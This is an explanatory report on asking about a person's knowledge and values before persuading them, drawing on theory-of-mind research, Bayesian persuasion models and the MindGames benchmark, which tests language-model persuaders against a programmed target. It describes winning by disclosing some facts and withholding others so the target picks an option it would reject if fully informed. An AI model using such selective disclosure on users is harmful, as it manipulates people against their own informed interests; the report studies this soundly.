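# Asking what people know and value before trying to persuade them

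## What it means to ask before persuading

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person (the target) believes or chooses by communicating with them, usually by talking. Some persuaders begin with their arguments, while others first ask what the target knows and cares about, then choose their arguments based on the answers. Salespeople, counsellors and door-to-door campaigners all use versions of the second approach, and conversational AI systems can too. People disagree about how much asking helps, and about whether it treats the target with more respect or only makes them easier to manipulate.

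Suppose Marta wants her brother Tom to give up meat. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same example in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Before trying to convince someone to go vegan, they write, it may be worth knowing whether the person values animal welfare, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking. Marta could ask about both Tom's informational state and his motivational state. His informational state is what he knows or believes about his options. He may not know that producing beef causes far more greenhouse gas emissions than growing beans, and he may wrongly believe that any dinner without meat takes an hour to make. His motivational state is what he values and how much, which could include animals, the climate and his free evenings.

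Marta needs to know both what Tom knows and what he values. A fact about emissions will move him only if it is new to him and he cares about the climate. Asking him about these things is elicitation, and changing what she says to fit him is tailoring. She can do either without the other. She might tailor her case to what she remembers of Tom from childhood, or ask him a dozen questions and then give the speech she gives everyone.

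In the studies of MindGames, a persuasion game that Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, an appeal is a question about what the target knows or values, such as "What do you know about the proposals?" A persuader who states a specific fact about one of the options makes a disclosure. The 2026 paper also uses "appeal" in its ordinary sense of a kind of argument, when it mentions appeals to emotion and authority as rhetorical strategies. From here on, "appeal" refers only to a question.

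### Four ways a question can matter

The most obvious reason to ask a question is to get information. If Marta asks Tom why he still eats meat, and he says he has twenty minutes between getting home and feeding his children, she knows to talk about quick recipes for now rather than the climate.

But the question may also change how Tom feels about Marta. Someone who feels listened to may like the listener more and believe them more readily. *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation*, a philosophical paper, defines "persuasion via trust" as the case in which one person believes something because another person said it. If Marta's questions work by building that sort of trust, they would work just as well if she immediately forgot Tom's answers.

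Tom may also persuade himself. When Marta asks what bothers him about factory farming, he has to come up with reasons, and he may find them more convincing than hers. Her wording matters, because if she asks why he likes steak, he will come up with reasons for eating meat.

Asking also has drawbacks. It takes time that Marta could have spent on her argument, and it may warn Tom that she is about to try to persuade him. Kołodziejczyk (2012) summarises the persuasion knowledge model in *Korzystanie z informacji o przekonaniach w tworzeniu argumentu perswazyjnego* (roughly, "Using information about beliefs in creating a persuasive argument"). The model describes how people learn to cope with attempts to persuade them, and how they use the same knowledge when they want to persuade others. Someone with enough of this knowledge may hear "Do you care about animals?" as the opening of a pitch and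 answer accordingly.

An experiment that doesn't separate these effects is hard to learn from. Suppose a charity trains half its canvassers to open with questions, and they win over more people than the others do. If the gain came from information, the charity could get the same result by giving each canvasser a note on the household instead. If it came from trust, or from people persuading themselves as they talked, the notes would be useless and the questions would work even for a canvasser who ignored the answers. A null result would be just as ambiguous, because the information might have helped while the lost time and the suspicion did equal harm.

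To separate the effect of the information a question gathers from the other effects of asking, a study has to vary what the persuader knows independently of what the persuader asks. MindGames does part of this. In its revealed condition, the persuader sees what the target knows and values at the start, and in its hidden condition, the persuader has to find out. In the strictest version, the target is a program that changes its choice only when new facts make another option better by its own fixed values. It cannot warm to the persuader, persuade itself or grow suspicious, so a question can help only through the information it gathers. This version isolates the effect of information but leaves out the other effects, which may matter a great deal when the target is a person.

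Counting the questions a persuader asks is a poor substitute for such a design. People often volunteer what they know and want, as Moore and colleagues point out, so a persuader who asks little may still learn a lot. Canvassers who like asking questions may also simply be better at their job.

### Predicting people and planning to change them

Using what one has learned about a target also requires theory of mind, the psychologists' term for understanding what people do in terms of what they perceive, believe and want. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves the marble to a box, and a child has to predict where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

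Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, argue that prediction is only one of two uses for theory of mind, and the one that needs it less. In their example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck that he saw in the north lot this morning, but the truck has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north. She might reason about his belief and his desire, but she might equally rely on a rule learned from experience, that when Harold wants Lebanese food, he goes wherever he last saw the truck. She can use that rule to predict correctly without reasoning about Harold's mind.

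Now suppose Grace wants Harold to find the truck. The correlations she knows can mislead her. Harold uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot, so his using that door predicts very well where he will eat. But if Grace urges him to leave by the south door today, he will walk out and turn north, because he still believes the truck is to the north. She needs a causal model, which she can use to predict what would happen if she changed something, rather than just what usually occurs together. With that model, she can see that she has to change Harold's belief, which she can do by telling him to look out of the south window.

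Conversely, an action that predicts almost nothing can be the right one. In a second version of the story, Grace wants Harold to find the truck without tipping off their officemate Luke. She lies to both men, saying there are free t-shirts in the south lot. Both believe her, but only Harold wants a t-shirt, so only he goes, and he finds the truck. Nobody would arrive at this plan by asking what normally precedes a visit to a food truck, because it depends on knowing what each man wants.

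A model of another person's mind need not be very detailed. "Harold wants Lebanese" leaves out whether he craves it or mildly prefers it, and whether he likes the food or the service. Ho and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a planner who tracked every detail would never finish comparing the options. Marta likewise needs to learn only what would change which argument she should use with Tom.

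Planning of this kind is slow and effortful, but people can also influence each other through habit, which takes less effort. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she may use it more often without thinking about his mind. In a review article, Ho and colleagues suggest that habit accounts for a large share of everyday influence and that people reserve planning for new goals and unfamiliar situations, though this is a hypothesis. They also leave open how anyone could tell, after a successful attempt, whether the person had reasoned about the other's mind or acted from habit. The same problem arises in persuasion. If Tom gives up meat after Marta's speech, she may have understood him, or her speech may be one that works on most people.

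Grace already knows what Harold wants and where he thinks the truck is, but many persuaders start without such knowledge. They have to realise that the target may have different information and values, work out which of these matter, think of questions that will reveal them, judge when the answers are sufficient, and then choose what to disclose by imagining how the target would respond. Moore and colleagues call this ability to plan changes in other people's minds "planning theory of mind", and they built MindGames to test whether language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, have it.

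### What children can do

Child psychologists had been using persuasion to study theory of mind for some time. In *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old*, Barajas, Linero and Alarcón (2022) describe an early study by Bartsch and London (2000), in which children aged 4 to 12 chose the argument most likely to get a story character's mother to buy a pet or a toy. The best argument was the one that fitted the mother's beliefs.

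Kołodziejczyk used the same method with 165 children aged four to eight. In one story, a girl called Basia wants a dog. Her father thinks it will wreck the furniture when everyone is out, and her mother thinks it will make too much noise. The children had to decide what Basia should say to each parent. Saying that the dog is quiet addresses her mother's worry but not her father's. Children earned a point for each parent whose worry their argument addressed. When they had to make up the arguments themselves, four-year-olds averaged 0.55 points out of 4, seven-year-olds 3.23, and eight-year-olds 2.67. Choosing between two ready-made arguments was easier. Four-year-olds averaged 4.96 out of 8 on that task, though guessing would have earned them about 4.

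It is less clear that this skill grows out of understanding false beliefs, which the task with Sally's marble tests. Kołodziejczyk found a modest correlation of 0.32, with age held constant, between understanding false beliefs and fitting the argument to the parent. Accounts of the earlier work conflict. Kołodziejczyk reports that Bartsch's group found no such link in a 2007 study of children aged three to seven, and that many children who understood false beliefs still ignored the listener's stated doubt. Barajas and colleagues report that Bartsch's studies, including one with children of that age, did find a link.

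In their own study, they asked 143 children to persuade a friend's mother to give them the last slice of a birthday cake. Children scored higher if they used a variety of arguments, and if their arguments were about the listener ("you are an excellent cook") rather than themselves ("I am very hungry"). Children's understanding of other people's emotions predicted their scores, and their understanding of beliefs did not improve the prediction. Perhaps flattery depends on understanding emotions in a way that addressing a worry about furniture does not, but the two tasks differ in too many respects to tell.

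These experiments don't test whether children ask about a listener's views before trying to persuade them. In the stories about pets and toys, the narrator tells the child the parent's objection, so the child has no need to ask. The tasks measure whether children use what they know about a listener. They score how well an argument fits the listener, without testing whether it persuades a real parent.

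### Five tests of success

"Did it work?" can therefore mean several things, and studies of persuasion often measure different ones. This report separates five tests. The first three follow the steps that Moore and colleagues set out, but the arrangement is the report's own.

1. The persuader asks the right question, about something that bears on the choice.
2. The persuader gets a true answer.
3. The persuader uses the answer in deciding what to say.
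4. The target changes their mind because of what the persuader then says.
5. The target would endorse the change if they were fully informed.

Marta can fail any of these tests. She fails the first if she asks Tom only whether he likes animals, when his real obstacle is lack of time. She fails the second if she asks what would make it hard to stop eating meat and Tom, embarrassed that he can barely cook, says he would miss the taste. She fails the third if he admits that the trouble is time and she still gives the talk about slaughterhouses that she had prepared. She fails the fourth if she gives him a set of fifteen-minute recipes instead, and he stops eating meat the following week because his doctor has frightened him about his cholesterol, without ever using the recipes.

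The last failure is the hardest to notice. Suppose the recipes do win Tom over, but Marta hasn't told him that they take two hours of chopping and soaking every Sunday. She asked the right question and used his true answer to change his mind, but that answer also made it easier for her to see which fact to hide. Tom cares about his time above all and would have said no if he had known about the two hours.

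Each test calls for different evidence. A transcript is enough to show whether a persuader asked, though the standard can be strict. One measure in the 2025 MindGames study counts a persuader as asking about the target's whole state only if the questions cover both what the target knows and what the target values. Checking the answer requires some independent knowledge of the target, which is easy to have with a programmed target and hard with a person. To see whether the answer changed what the persuader said, a researcher has to compare what the same persuader says to targets who answer differently. The fourth test needs a comparison group, and the fifth needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as the choice the target would make with all the facts.

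A persuader can score high on the fourth test and still be certain to fail the fifth. Moore and colleagues designed their game so that a target who knew everything would reject the persuader's preferred proposal. The persuader therefore wins by telling some of the truth and holding back the rest. *Controlling the message*, a study of preschoolers, treats teaching and deceiving as two uses of this skill. In both, the speaker picks information that supports the belief they want the listener to form and is unlikely to support any other. This can mean leaving things out, as when a teacher holds back the exceptions until the pupil has grasped the rule or a politician doesn't mention the unpopular half of a bill.

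Passing the fifth test also doesn't show that the persuader did nothing wrong. Harold, who went to the south lot for a t-shirt and found the lunch he had wanted, might endorse where he ended up. Ho and colleagues note that his moral judgment of Grace will still depend on whether he accepts that she lied to help him. Many accounts treat manipulation as a fault in how one person influences another, and on those accounts Grace may have manipulated Harold even though he got what he wanted.

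## What formal models say about the value of asking

Suppose Marta gets one chance to make her case to Tom. She thinks he eats meat either because he is short of time, with probability 0.6, or because he knows little about emissions, with probability 0.4. If time is the obstacle, a set of quick recipes would win him over with probability 0.5 and a talk about the climate with probability 0.1. If ignorance is the obstacle, the talk would work with probability 0.4 and the recipes with probability 0.1. Without asking, she should offer the recipes, which succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. If she learned his obstacle first, she would succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46.

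Learning the obstacle is therefore worth 0.12 to her. Its value would be zero if the recipes were the better choice either way, but it can't be negative, because she can ignore what she has learned and offer the recipes anyway. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967, showing that a person with coherent preferences always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it (*Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence*, 2024). Frank Ramsey had anticipated him in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that leaves the learner unsure, so it would also cover a vague answer from Tom.

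Good's proof assumes that the evidence costs nothing and that gathering it doesn't change anything that determines whether the person's options succeed. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, reports the usual defence, which he describes as lore, that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning.

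Good's conditions more or less hold if Tom's wife tells Marta privately what the obstacle is, but they may not if Marta asks Tom himself, because the question uses up part of the conversation and may warn him that a pitch is coming. If the warning cut her chance of success by a quarter, to 0.345, whatever she said next, she would have gained almost nothing by asking. If it cut her chance by a third, to 0.31, she would have done better not to ask.

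Tom also chooses his answer, and his choice may depend on how he expects Marta to use it. Economists have studied this problem with a model in which the target is fully rational and knows exactly what the persuader wants.

### Persuading a rational target

The model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which calls the persuader the sender and the target the receiver. Both start with the same belief about some fact. The persuader chooses a way of producing evidence about it, such as an investigation or a product trial. The target sees both the method and the result, updates her belief by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence), and then does whatever is best for her.

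In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The judge thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and she will convict if that probability reaches 0.5. If the prosecutor runs an investigation that always finds the truth, the judge convicts 30 per cent of defendants. He does better with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people then look guilty. The judge knows this, so when she sees an incriminating result, she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a target who is indifferent does what the persuader wants. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

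The prosecutor cannot push this any further, because a rational person's beliefs after seeing evidence must average out to her belief before seeing it. If her belief starts at 0.3 and a bad result lowers it to zero, a good result can raise it to a threshold *t* with probability at most 0.3/*t*.

The persuader must also commit to the method in advance and cannot hide or distort the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic in some settings. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, researchers must register clinical trials before enrolling patients, and software companies let customers try a limited version. The assumption describes ordinary conversation poorly. But Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a persuader who cannot commit never gains more than one who can, so the model gives an upper limit on what persuasion can achieve with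 a rational target.

### A target who may hide how easily he is persuaded

Suppose Marta now wants Tom to subscribe to a weekly box of vegetarian meals. Both think the meals would suit him with probability 0.3. Tom values meals that suit him at 1 and meals that don't at 0. The subscription costs him, in money and bother, either 0.5 or 0.75. Tom knows which, but Marta thinks the two are equally likely. He will subscribe if the probability that the meals suit him is at least his cost, so his threshold is either 0.5 or 0.75.

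Marta can't lie about the meals, but she can choose the length of the free trial. If the meals suit Tom, any trial goes well. If they don't, the trial may still go well by luck, though a long trial is less likely to. Suppose that with a short trial, unsuitable meals pass three times in seven. A success then raises Tom's belief to 0.5, and it happens with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. With a long trial, unsuitable meals pass only one time in seven. A success then raises his belief to 0.75, and it happens with probability 0.3/0.75 = 0.4.

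If Marta knew Tom's threshold, she would choose the trial to match, and he would subscribe with probability 0.6 or 0.4, which averages 0.5. If she doesn't know it, she has to choose one trial for both cases. The short trial can persuade Tom only if his threshold is 0.5, so his average probability of subscribing is 0.3. The long trial can persuade him at either threshold, so the probability is 0.4. A more elaborate trial with several grades of result can't do better, because a result that raises Tom's belief to 0.5 persuades him only half as often as one that raises it to 0.75, but uses up two thirds as much of his initial belief of 0.3.

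Knowing the threshold is therefore worth 0.1 to Marta, and if Tom is candid, she can get all of it by asking him how sure he would need to be. But suppose Tom foresees how she will use his answer. If his threshold is 0.5 and he admits it, he gets the short trial. When it goes well, the meals are worth on average what they cost him, so he gains nothing by subscribing. If he claims that his threshold is 0.75, he gets the long trial. It goes well with probability 0.4, and he then gains 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 on average, so the lie is worth 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 to him. If his threshold really is 0.75, he has no reason to lie, because a successful short trial wouldn't persuade him. So Tom says 0.75 and gets the long trial whatever his threshold is, and Marta ends up where she would have been without asking.

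| What Marta does | Tom subscribes if his threshold is 0.5 | Tom subscribes if it is 0.75 | Average | What Tom gains if his threshold is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the threshold, or asks a candid Tom | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Doesn't ask, short trial | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Doesn't ask, long trial | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Asks a strategic Tom | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Marta might try to give Tom a reason to be honest. If Tom is easily persuaded, he will tell the truth only when doing so leaves him with at least the 0.1 he could get by lying. To give him that much, she has to cut the probability that he ends up with unsuitable meals from 0.3 to 0.1. He then subscribes with probability 0.4, and she gains nothing. She could instead make the lie less attractive by offering anyone who claims a high threshold a worse trial, one that sometimes goes badly even when the meals are right.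 But for every subscriber she gained that way among low-threshold people, she would lose two among high-threshold people.

If Tom answered candidly, he would help Marta but leave himself worse off. A target who understands this has reason to exaggerate his doubts, as people do when a car dealer asks how much they like the car.

### When asking for a report adds nothing

The example is a special case of a theorem that Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016) proved in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, which *Econometrica* published in 2017. They compare two kinds of persuader. One asks the target to report his private type, meaning whatever he knows about himself that affects his choice, and fits the evidence to the report. The other shows the same evidence to everyone. Their theorem is that the persuader who asks can achieve nothing that the other cannot, provided that several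 assumptions hold:

- The target has only two choices, to act or not to act.
- His gain from acting rises in a straight line with the fact at issue. In the basic version, it is the benefit of acting minus his private cost.
- His type is independent of that fact, so it holds no clue about whether acting is a good idea.
- The persuader's payoff depends on whether the target acts, and perhaps also on how well the target does.
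- The persuader commits to a method in advance and cannot offer money.

The proof uses a graph of the target's expected gain against his private cost. For any fixed way of answering the persuader's question and responding to her messages, the graph is a straight line, because each extra unit of cost lowers his expected gain by the same amount. A strategic target picks whichever way is best for him, so his actual gain follows the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which is always convex. It also can't fall below what he would get with no evidence or rise above what he would get with complete evidence. Kolotilin and colleagues show that a persuader can produce any curve that meets these conditions by giving everyone the same body of evidence. The curve's steepness at each cost is the probability that a target with that cost acts, so the curve also determines the persuader's payoff.

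The theorem concerns persuaders who have to ask for the target's type. A persuader who could see the type would usually do better, as Marta would have done by 0.1. MindGames has a version of this contrast in its revealed and hidden conditions. If the target answers strategically, the theorem gives one reason to expect a gap between those conditions even for a persuader who asks perfect questions.

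Research into targets can still be useful under the theorem, because the best single body of evidence depends on how types are distributed in the population. If more than two thirds of Marta's customers had the low threshold, she should switch everyone to the short trial, because it would win over more than 0.4 of them. She might learn this from an anonymous survey, and customers would have little reason to lie in it, since one person's answer would not change the trial they received.

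Kolotilin and colleagues apply the theorem to a government that censors the media. The government cares about its citizens' welfare and about how many of them act as it wishes, for instance by voting for it. Under a fairly mild condition on how opinions are distributed, its best policy is to permit every outlet that is loyal enough and ban the rest. It would gain nothing by restricting each reader to a single outlet they choose.

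### When asking a strategic target helps

The theorem fails if the target has more than two choices. In their 2017 supplement, Kolotilin and colleagues construct a case in which asking strictly helps. In our example, Tom could carry on as he is, give up meat on weekdays, or give it up altogether. Marta cares only about whether he gives it up altogether. Tom is either keen or reluctant, and probably reluctant.

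Marta can offer a keen Tom a trade. She tells him exactly when vegetarian food suits him well enough to make giving up meat on weekdays worthwhile. In return, the result that leads him to give up meat altogether also covers a few cases in which he would have been better off giving it up only on weekdays. A keen Tom accepts if the detail helps him more than those few mistakes hurt him. A reluctant Tom gains nothing by pretending to be keen, because he would keep eating meat in the cases the detail identifies. Marta therefore gets a keen Tom to give up meat altogether a little more often, and still persuades a reluctant Tom as often as before. Kolotilin and colleagues show that she could not produce the same pattern of choices by giving everyone the same evidence.

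Asking can also help with only two choices if there are at least three possible states of the world and the target's gains aren't linear. For example, the meals might be good, dull or inedible, and people might differ in how much worse they find an inedible meal than a dull one. In the case where asking is useless, people differ only in how much convincing they need, and everyone who needs less has a reason to claim to need more. Asking becomes useful when people want to know different things, since the persuader can then offer each person evidence that the others don't want.

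In *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design*, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022) model a persuader who asks targets to report their type. The persuader publishes a menu with one evidence rule for each possible type, the target reports a type, and the persuader applies the matching rule. Castiglioni et al. look for the best menu under which every type does at least as well by reporting truthfully as by claiming to be another (incentive compatibility). Their model allows any finite number of choices and states and does not require straight-line payoffs.

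They state that the report lets the persuader raise her expected payoff. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, because their model covers many cases that the theorem excludes. But the model also covers Marta's trial, where the report adds nothing to her expected payoff, so their statement is better read as "can raise" than as "always raises". Within the model, the report can't lower her expected payoff, because she can always fill the menu with copies of one rule.

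Their main result concerns computation. Without a report, no efficient method for choosing a single rule can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff, unless computer scientists are badly wrong about which problems are hard. With a report, a persuader can find the best menu by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers handle well. If everyone sees the same evidence, the persuader has to work out how every type would respond to each message. With ten types and three choices, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible combinations of responses. A menu with one rule for each type needs only three messages per rule, one recommending each choice, or thirty in all. Asking may therefore help a persuader who has to plan for many kinds of people by simplifying her own problem, even where someone with unlimited computing power would gain little from it.

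### Learning about the target from someone or something else

A persuader who worries that the target will answer strategically can learn about the target from another source. In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) study a persuader who consults an oracle that simulates the target. She describes a way of producing evidence and a particular message, and the oracle truthfully reports whether the target would act on that message. They suggest the oracle could stand for a focus group, an experiment on a small share of a website's users, or a machine-learning model that predicts a customer's behavior.

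The oracle has no stake in the outcome, so it answers as a perfectly candid target would. Marta needs only one query, which asks whether Tom would subscribe after a successful short trial. The reply reveals his threshold and lets her earn the full 0.5. With more types, she needs more queries. Three yes-or-no queries can distinguish at most eight groups of people, even if she chooses each one after seeing the last reply. Harris and colleagues give an efficient method for choosing a fixed number of queries, which also works when each query reduces her payoff. They assume that the persuader can rank targets from most to least willing and that the target has two choices. For more general kinds of query, the problem becomes computationally hard.

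Good's reasoning applies again here. Extra queries never hurt when they are free, and the target has no chance to shape the replies. Harris and colleagues add that it makes no difference to the target whether he knows about the queries, because he can see the persuader's method of producing evidence and judge it for himself. This depends on her being committed to that method. In a conversation, Tom can't see which facts Marta would have mentioned if the facts had been different, so he might care very much that she had rehearsed her speech on a copy of him.

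A persuader can also learn what people know by watching what they do. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) describes an online marketplace whose customers also read a review site that the marketplace can't see. In each round, the marketplace chooses how to reveal a product's quality and then sees only whether the customer buys. It varies the strength of the evidence and looks for the points at which the purchase rate jumps. Each jump corresponds to something customers may have read elsewhere, and the marketplace can infer from the jump's size how likely they were to read it. The marketplace then settles on one way of revealing quality.

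This works, but slowly. Vurankaya and Topcu measure performance by regret, the total payoff lost compared with a persuader who knew how the review site worked from the start. Their method guarantees regret of order *T*^(3/4) over *T* rounds, up to smaller factors. The guaranteed average loss per round therefore shrinks like 1/*T*^(1/4), so halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds. That is practical for a marketplace with a million customers but not for Marta, who is trying to persuade one brother. The model also assumes that customers buy whenever it is in their interest that day. Someone who expected to deal with the same seller for years might turn down a few good offers to seem harder to persuade, which would be another way of lying about his threshold.

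### Trust, and what the models leave out

The targets in all these models know what the persuader wants and can see the rule she uses to produce evidence, so a question can't reveal her intentions or make them suspicious. If she isn't committed to a rule they can see, an honest answer can change how the target interprets what he hears next.

Suppose Marta's recipes either need a long preparation session every Sunday or don't, and Tom thinks the two are equally likely. Marta never mentions long preparation. If the preparation is short and she doesn't know that he cares about time, she mentions it only three times in ten. If she says nothing about preparation, Tom should therefore raise the probability that it is long only from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.59. Now suppose she has asked what matters to him, and he has said that it is time. She would then certainly mention short preparation,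 so if she says nothing about it, he can conclude that the preparation is long.

A suspicious Tom can thus answer truthfully and still protect himself by noticing what Marta leaves out, while a trusting Tom takes what she says at face value and infers nothing from her silence. Asking helps a persuader most when the target is both candid and trusting, like the "naively rational" programmed target in MindGames. Results with such a target may overstate what asking would achieve with people who guard their answers.

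The models may also understate the value of asking, because they assume that a persuader can send any amount of evidence without effort and that the target absorbs all of it. In practice, time and attention are limited. If Marta can make only three points before Tom loses interest, she needs to know which three matter to him, even if she has nothing to hide. Tom has a reason to answer truthfully, because a false answer would get him three points he doesn't care about. The need to choose among points may be the most common reason for asking in ordinary life.

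The targets also know their own costs and values, which are fixed, so asking about them can't win the targets' trust or lead them to persuade themselves, as it might with a person.

Finally, in these models a person can be persuaded rationally without benefiting from it. Because Tom can always ignore the evidence, he never does worse on average than he would have done with none. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in the real world, limited rationality may be to blame. Yet if Tom admits to the low threshold and the short trial goes well, he subscribes to meals that half the time are wrong for him, and that he would have refused if he had known everything. This happens even though he reasoned correctly and Marta told no lies.

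## The MindGames test against a programmed target

Moore and colleagues programmed the MindGames target to truthfully answer any question about what it knows or likes, so a persuader who thinks to ask the right two questions can learn everything they need in one exchange.

### The rules

The persuader and the target discuss three proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three attributes, which makes nine facts in all. In one of five cover stories, the proposals are policies on language models, and the attributes are safety, speed of development and public trust. In another, a school is deciding whether to stop serving meat, and the attributes are cost, student choice and animal suffering. The persuader knows all nine facts and has to win the target over to one particular proposal. The target begins with five of the facts.

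The target "likes" an attribute the designers assigned a value of +1, "dislikes" one assigned −1, and is indifferent to one assigned 0. It scores each proposal by adding up the effects it has information about, with the sign reversed for attributes it dislikes, and chooses the proposal with the highest score. Unknown effects count as zero. If two proposals tie for first place, it keeps the one it preferred earlier.

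The persuader speaks first and sends eight messages of up to 300 characters. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labels any disclosures and appeals in each message, and the programmed target then replies from a script. The target repeats back the facts it has heard, answers any questions, and volunteers nothing. If a message contains neither a fact nor a question, the target replies that it is "a perfectly rational agent" and will answer questions about what it knows or likes. Persuaders cannot give it false facts, and it accepts whatever they say as true.

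The persuader sees the target's knowledge and values on screen in the revealed condition, but not in the hidden condition. A persuader in the revealed condition can win the game with a single message.

Moore and colleagues generated 10,000 games with a constraint solver, a program that searches for combinations meeting fixed conditions, and drew 100 of them at random. In every game, the target initially prefers one proposal and would prefer another if it knew everything. It chooses the persuader's proposal only if the persuader reveals some of the missing facts and withholds others. They included the third proposal so that simple strategies, such as disclosing everything, would fail.

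### One game, step by step

The following game, invented as an example, meets these conditions. The persuader wants A, and the target likes safety, speed and trust equally. The target doesn't know the four facts marked "unknown".

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at the start | Score after two disclosures | Score with all nine facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
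| B | 0 | +1 (unknown) | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (unknown) | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts with C. The persuader wins by disclosing both that A raises speed and that C lowers safety. If the persuader discloses only A's effect on speed, A and C tie at 1, and the target stays with C. If the persuader discloses only C's effect on safety, all three tie at 0, and the target again stays with C. If the persuader discloses everything, the target chooses B.

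The order of disclosures can matter too. Suppose the persuader also mentions that B raises speed. If they say this after the two winning facts, A and B tie and the target stays with A. But if they disclose B's speed and C's safety first, the target moves to B. Disclosing that A raises speed then only produces a tie, so the target stays with B. The persuader can't take back what they have said, and no remaining fact would help.

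Now suppose the target dislikes speed and everything else is the same. The two winning disclosures give A a score of −1 and leave B and C tied at 0, so the target stays with C. (Nothing could win this target over to A, so the solver would have rejected the game.) At the start, though, both targets put C first, with A and B tied behind it, so a persuader who asks only "Which proposal do you prefer?" gets the same answer from both. The persuader has to ask about the attributes to tell them apart.

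### What counts as a question

Moore and colleagues distinguish appeals to the target's motivational state (what it likes), appeals to its informational state (what it knows), and a third kind, which they call inferential. The question "What is your preferred proposal?" is inferential because the answer depends on both states.

Moore and colleagues' main measure is the share of games in which the persuader's questions covered the target's whole state, meaning every attribute and everything it might know about every proposal. A request to rank all three proposals also counts as full coverage, although the ranking doesn't reveal the values or knowledge behind it. They therefore repeat the analysis without inferential questions such as this one. The shares fall markedly for every kind of persuader, but people still ask much more than language models do.

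The main measure is loose enough that one successful game, about schools, would count as having complete questions even though the person never asked what the target knew. The person asked "what are you choosing" and then "what do you like and dislike". The target disliked all three attributes. The person pointed out that the target's current favourite would increase economic competitiveness and that A would decrease it, and the target switched to A.

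The results also depend on how accurately GPT-4o labels the messages, because the program reacts only to what GPT-4o detects. For the second MindGames paper, Moore and colleagues had one person check its labels on 74 messages, drawn from 9,088 across all their experiments. The human rater and GPT-4o agreed 94.6 per cent of the time on whether a message contained an appeal. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.841. Agreement on disclosures was lower, at 89.2 per cent with a kappa of 0.778. GPT-4o missed eight of the 34 messages in which the human rater saw a disclosure. The target repeats facts back, which gives persuaders some protection from such errors, since they can notice that a fact is missing and state it again.

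### What luck would achieve

For a chance baseline, Moore and colleagues imagine a persuader who states facts at random, sometimes repeating one. Of the nine facts, two are needed to win, two would prevent a win, and five make no difference because the target already knows them. The one-third chance of picking the right proposal at random from three is the wrong baseline, because the target starts out against the persuader's proposal and moves to it only after the persuader discloses the right facts.

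Suppose this persuader makes *n* random statements. Each avoids the two spoiling facts with probability 7/9, so all of them do with probability (7/9)^*n*. Given that they do, each statement is equally likely to be any of the other seven facts. The chance that a particular needed fact never comes up is then (6/7)^*n*, and the chance that neither comes up is (5/7)^*n*. Adding the two chances of missing one fact counts the cases that miss both twice, so one has to be added back. The probability of winning is

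P(win) = (7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*].

With six statements, this is 0.221 × (1 − 0.793 + 0.133), or about 0.075. Disclosing fewer statements is more likely to miss a needed fact, and disclosing more is more likely to include a spoiling one, so random disclosure can succeed at most 7.5 per cent of the time. The 2025 study tested persuaders against a higher baseline of 10 per cent.

The formula is a little strict, since in the game above the persuader could mention one fact about B after winning without changing the target's choice. More importantly, someone can beat 7.5 per cent without understanding the target's values. A persuader who knew only which four facts were new to the target, and picked two of them at random, would win one game in six. In that game, a persuader could also learn that the target favours C, then disclose everything about A and C but nothing about B. This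 approach fails when A has a drawback the target doesn't know about. The 2026 paper concedes that the baseline does not rule out simple heuristics, so a score somewhat above it is weak evidence of planning.

### People against the program

For the 2025 study, Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person played up to five games, each with a different cover story, and earned a one-dollar bonus for every win. After exclusions, 202 games remained in the hidden condition and 199 in the revealed condition.

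People won 29 per cent of the hidden games, well above chance. They won 22 per cent of the revealed games, although the answers to the questions they needed to ask were on the screen. Moore and colleagues had predicted that people would do better in the revealed games. The gap may be noise, because a difference this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time if the conditions were equally hard. The researchers also had to repeat the revealed condition later because of an error, so the games in the two conditions were not all played during the same period.

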